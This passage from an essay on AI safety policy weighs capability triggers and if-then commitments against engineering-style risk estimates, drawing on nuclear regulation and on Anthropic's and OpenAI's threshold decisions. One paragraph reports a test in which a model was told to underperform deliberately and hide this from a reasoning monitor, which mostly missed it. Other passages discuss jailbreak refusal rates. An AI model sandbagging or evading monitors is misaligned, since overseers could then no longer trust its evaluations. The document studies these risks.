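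Who makes the rules also matters. The AEC could refuse a licence, whereas AI companies mostly write and apply their own thresholds. Even the AEC had a conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1972 critics accused it of silencing one of its own experts at hearings on emergency cooling. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC.

Better risk estimates did not make the fixed rules unnecessary. Seventy years after the first licensing rules, a reactor's owner still has to show that the plant can withstand a list of assumed accidents. This suggests that AI developers could keep their capability thresholds even if they learned to estimate risk well, and that a good risk estimate wouldn't justify weak safeguards.

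Nuclear engineers had the advantage of a slowly changing technology. Part 53 allows up to five years between updates of a plant's risk analysis, while four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

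## The case for capability triggers under deep uncertainty

Defenders of capability triggers reply to the engineers that AI developers have too little time and evidence to estimate the risks well. Developers release new models every few months, whereas Rasmussen's team of nearly 60 people needed about two years to draft its study of reactor accidents. The most careful defenders accept much of the engineers' criticism, but argue that companies should rely mainly on triggers until somebody can estimate the risks better.

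### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

An engineer designing a bridge may have a hundred years of flood records for the river. The engineer can use them to estimate how often the water will reach a given height, though not when the next big flood will come. This is ordinary risk, where people know roughly what could happen and how often.

Researchers who study long-term planning use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts can't agree on how one event leads to another, how probable the events are, or how to value the outcomes. Planning sea defences for 2100 is a typical case. Scientists have rival models of how fast the ice sheets will melt, the models give different probabilities, and residents disagree about how much to spend now on protecting people who aren't born yet.

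AI-assisted catastrophes involve all of these disagreements. Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed about how events lead to one another, specifically whether skill at hacking puzzles carries over to real malware. Estimates of the chance of a very large disease outbreak differ by a factor of 200 or more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the disagreement about values. Somebody has to decide how to weigh a model's potential harms against benefits such as scientific advances, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of this is uncertain.

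People who can't agree on a forecast may still agree on a plan that changes with the evidence. A city could build a low sea wall on wide foundations and commit to raising it once the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. Residents who expect little change can accept this because the city may never have to pay for the higher wall, and those who expect a lot can accept it because the work will start when it becomes necessary. The plan works only if the measurement tracks the danger closely and gives the builders enough warning. A tide gauge does both, and much of the dispute about capability triggers is over whether capability tests do.

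### If-then commitments

In AI policy, a plan of this kind is called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if they aren't ready. Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to define such policies and argue for them in public. METR's policy director, Painter, describes the commitments in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025) as conditional red lines that also give companies a roadmap for their safety work.

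Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the triggering capability a tripwire and proposes six candidates. His main example involves someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

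People with very different expectations can support such a commitment without settling who is right. Suppose the safeguards would cost $50 million. A sceptic who thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will need them next year would put the expected cost at $1 million, while someone who thinks the chance is 90% would put it at $45 million.

The safeguards matter as much as the trigger. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability threshold by a model's capabilities together with "adequate mitigations", drawing on work by METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under this definition, a company hasn't finished setting a threshold until it has said what counts as adequate.

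Put together from these writings, the reply to the engineers has four premises:

1. There is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes, so probability figures would mislead people.
2. A model can contribute to a given catastrophe only if it has a certain dangerous capability, so a trigger set low enough limits the risk.
3. Outsiders can check a trigger that a company has fixed in advance, and the trigger binds the company when it would rather release.
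4. Developers can use capability triggers now.

Therefore developers should, for the time being, decide mainly by capability triggers.

### Deciding without a record of catastrophes

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024) gives the fullest argument that probabilities aren't yet available. American nuclear regulators assess a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactive material. AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do, so its list of possible harms is much longer and vaguer. Even for weapons alone, an assessor would need to know which attackers a model can help, with which weapons, and at which steps, and there are no past cases to learn from. Karnofsky thinks well-grounded probabilities may be unavailable until models that clearly pose the danger exist.

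He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through his spouse, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to check his argument carefully, though the lack of past cases is easy to confirm.

Koessler and colleagues add that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates and that weak methods make this easy. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who might want to carry out an attack.

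Critics can reply that a developer doesn't need a number, since the US military's safety standard and the EU Code both allow ratings in words, and Anthropic already publishes some. The defenders' best answer is that such ratings hide the disagreement without removing it. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators in other industries rarely express risk limits in words.

That answer shows why a verbal rating is a poor basis for a strict release rule, but it isn't a reason to leave the rating out. Reviewers can question the reasoning behind a rating, as METR did with Anthropic's, even when they can't check the result. And a company that deploys a model without estimating the risk still accepts it. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, that could be a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the model's help.

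The argument from a lack of records is also weaker for some dangers than for others. Cybercrime has been happening for decades, and the estimates of its cost, though rough, are based on real losses. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on small-scale harms and near misses, and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face are starting to provide some.

### When a capability is necessary for the harm

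The most attractive feature of a trigger is that it can limit a risk without anybody knowing how many attackers there are. Suppose a harm *H* can happen only if a model has capability *C*. Then

P(*H*) = P(*C*) × P(*H* given *C*) ≤ P(*C*).

If good tests leave only a 1% chance that the model has the capability, the chance of the harm is at most 1%, even if there are many would-be attackers. In practice it should be lower, because an attacker also has to succeed at many other steps.

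For a catastrophe, though, 1% is a high limit. If developers released 20 models a year, each with an independent 1% chance of having a missed capability, the chance of at least one miss in a year would be about 18%.

A capability is also usually a matter of degree. Under Karnofsky's example figure of 10%, a model that gave an amateur a 9% chance of success would stay below the tripwire and need no special safeguards. If 20 amateurs tried each year, an average of 1.8 would succeed. If one tried every 50 years, there would be one success about every 550 years. So nobody can tell whether 10% is low enough without some idea of how many people will try, which is the kind of estimate the trigger was supposed to make unnecessary.

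Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer, with developers acting when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire. Most of their tests are easier than the real task, so a model should start passing them some time before it can do the real task. A buffer protects against errors in measuring the capability, but it can't correct a misplaced tripwire. Setting the trigger very low would also cause a problem, because almost every new model would set it off, as already happens with most of Anthropic's quick biology tests.

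Some harms don't require rare capabilities. In Anterola and colleagues' estimate, most of the added harm from a public release of Mythos Preview came from phishing and other simple crimes, which weaker models can also help with. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many smaller incidents. He thinks people may do best to notice and react to harms that build up this way. This is reasonable for phishing, because banks and police see the effects quickly and can respond. But a company could comply with all its triggers and still add billions of dollars a year to the cost of crime.

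The danger of a capability also depends on what other people do. Karnofsky points out that strict enough controls on materials and on technologies such as DNA synthesis might make some weapons infeasible even for somebody with expert advice. A trigger suited to today's controls would be too strict if those controls became much tighter, and too loose if governments relaxed them. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary.

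### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Cases make it easier to judge the claim that a trigger binds a company. Anthropic's policy used to group safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it had reached the relevant capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below it. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need ASL-3 but began preparing the safeguards for later models, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

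Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections but applied them as a precaution. Classifiers checked what users typed and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the weights. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow a theft because model weights are so large. If the weights filled 2 terabytes and a thief could send out only 100 gigabytes a day unnoticed, the theft would take 20 days.

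Anthropic was fairly clear about what the safeguards had to withstand. The security measures were meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The classifiers were meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", methods that consistently get around a model's protections, rather than to hide single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. These aims are closer to a nuclear design-basis accident than the capability threshold was, because they describe an attack and what should happen when someone attempts it. But Anthropic didn't say how often an attack could succeed before the safeguards were inadequate.

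The episode is good evidence that a trigger can change what a company does. In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers and that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. It added that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies had since built comparable classifiers. Anthropic has reasons to praise its own policy, but anyone can see that the safeguards exist.

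It is less clear that the commitment held. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of changing an earlier commitment. A commenter asks how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The difference doesn't matter for the classifiers, which run in both cases, but it would matter for any promise that applies only once a model has definitely crossed the threshold.

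Anthropic had more trouble with the higher levels. It had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later, and then found that the strongest safeguards it had in mind might be impossible for one company to implement. It cites a RAND report's statement that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but it judged that this would undermine the policy's purpose. It restructured the policy instead, partly because of this problem and partly because its capability levels had proved so ambiguous. Anthropic therefore followed the trigger while the required safeguards were feasible, and rewrote the rule before it had to meet the most demanding ones.

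Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments were unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He sees the commitments as prototypes for regulation and suggests that early versions include escape clauses, so that a careful company may stop following its commitments if a careless one is close to building a more capable model. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It is honest to include such clauses, given the competition, but they let a company suspend a trigger when a rival catches up, which is when the pressure to release is greatest.

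He asks critics to look less at how rigorous the commitments are and more at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. Frequency alone is a poor measure, because a company can revise a policy to weaken it. Anthropic's February 2026 revision strengthened its policy by adding public risk reports and weakened it by dropping the promise to pause. Readers can tell these changes apart only because the company published its old rules and its reasons for changing them.

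*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests gauging how far standards have moved by imagining what somebody might have promised in 2020, such as to pause if an AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since shown such behaviour or come close. Nobody made such a promise at the time, and the right trigger is easy to choose in hindsight. But the exercise supports writing triggers down early, because people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them.

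### OpenAI's Astra

A stricter test came in August 2026, when OpenAI warned that a model called Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The table shows what happened between the first warning and the release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
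| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

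OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached its first conclusion the night before publication. The company acted while still unsure, as Anthropic had with Opus 4.

The threshold explains only part of the delays. OpenAI also attributes them to the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra. But some measures do follow directly from the capability finding. Before 7 August, the new monitoring covered training and evaluation runs that used tools. Afterwards it covered every internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also required its strictest security for work with Astra, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to meet the new standard. OpenAI accepted these delays despite commercial reasons to hurry, which supports the claim that capability triggers constrain developers.

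OpenAI could also give unusually direct evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but warns that the model may have seen some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on it than the previous model and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

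This was possible because testers can let a model carry out a real attack on a computer they own, but nobody can do the same with a biological weapon. OpenAI tests for Critical capability in biology with stand-in tasks, such as predicting how a mutation changes a protein. It admits that setting thresholds for these new tests is difficult, and it based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein test, below the threshold of 0.60. The claim that outsiders can check a trigger is therefore much better supported for hacking than for biology.

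The safeguards are harder to check than the capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the condition in the company's framework, but it doesn't give a level of risk that would count as sufficient. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The refusal rate covers only the model's own refusals, and an attacker would also face classifiers and account checks. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power at first. These layers may well reduce the risk a great deal, but readers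 can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the model if the refusal rate had been 80%.

The decision also stayed inside the company. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Astra was released to the public 27 days after the first warning. That may show how quickly a company can strengthen its safeguards when a trigger requires it, or it may show that the requirement was easy to satisfy. With a stated limit on the remaining risk, an outside reviewer could have tried to determine which explanation was right.

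Astra also showed that future triggers could miss abilities that a model hides. OpenAI instructed the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that reads its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor. Hidden ability could undermine a finding that a model is still below a threshold, though not a finding that it has crossed one. Engineers would have the same problem, because their risk estimates would use the same tests.

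### Risk thresholds as a guide to capability thresholds

Both cases show that companies can use capability triggers now, which is a good reason to have them but doesn't show that capability is the right thing to measure. In Koessler and colleagues' ordering, training compute is the easiest to measure but the worst guide to risk, capability is harder to measure but a better guide, and risk itself is what matters but is the hardest to estimate. Ease of use can't settle the choice, because it would favor compute, which hardly anybody recommends as the basis for decisions. Developers can also use other methods now, such as listing hazardous events or testing their safeguards against an assumed attacker.

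Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, then use these to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely primarily on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk threshold might be a limit, in percentage points, on how much a model may raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

For example, a company might decide that a model should add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. It could then ask experts how much a model without special safeguards would raise that chance at different levels of ability.

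| What the model can do | Experts' range for the added yearly chance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Answer textbook questions | 0.0001 to 0.002 |
| Guide a graduate through laboratory problems | 0.003 to 0.06 |
| Replace an expert adviser | 0.05 to 1 |

The ranges are wide, but the first is entirely below the limit and the last is entirely above it. The company cautiously sets its trigger at the middle level, where the limit falls inside the range. It then tests each new model for the ability to guide laboratory work, and doesn't need a new risk estimate for every release. If the experts later halve their figures because DNA suppliers have tightened their checks, the top of the middle range is still above the limit, at 0.03, so the trigger doesn't change. Critics who think the limit should be 0.001 can see that even the textbook level might be too dangerous under that limit.

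This answers much of the engineers' complaint about traceability. Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk threshold also lets a company compare dangers in the same units. Without one, its biology trigger might allow a hundred times as much expected harm as its cyber trigger, and nobody would notice.

An AI company with separate risk limits for biology, hacking and loss of control would need to check what they add up to. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90.

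Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them. If a risk estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for further tests by outsiders. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk, if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is a big loophole, because today's estimates are so poor that a company could nearly always find a good reason to distrust them. Requiring the company to publish both the estimate and its reason for overruling it would make the loophole harder to abuse.

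They also believe that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits. Regulators couldn't simply copy a figure from another industry. Koessler and colleagues found that the yearly probability regulators are willing to accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Companies rely on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, but the low scores for risk tolerance in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggest that they have skipped the step that was supposed to justify where the thresholds are set.

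### What experts think of thresholds

Schuett and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how widely people share these views. In autumn 2024 the team invited 379 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements. Of these experts, 268 came from an OECD network and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Members of the public could comment separately.

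Participants generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold for different purposes, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They agreed with the defenders of triggers that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and with the engineers that the limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply. Many worried that companies would underestimate risks, intentionally or not, and so stay below a risk threshold.

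If a model exceeded a threshold, most participants wanted the company to disclose this publicly, as OpenAI did with Astra. They didn't agree on what else the company should do.

The results support thresholds in general less strongly than they may seem to. Schuett and colleagues never directly asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. Some participants questioned whether they are. Jonas Schuett, the lead author, had co-written the paper that recommends using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, so the choice of statements may reflect that view. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should be justified but reached no consensus on how.
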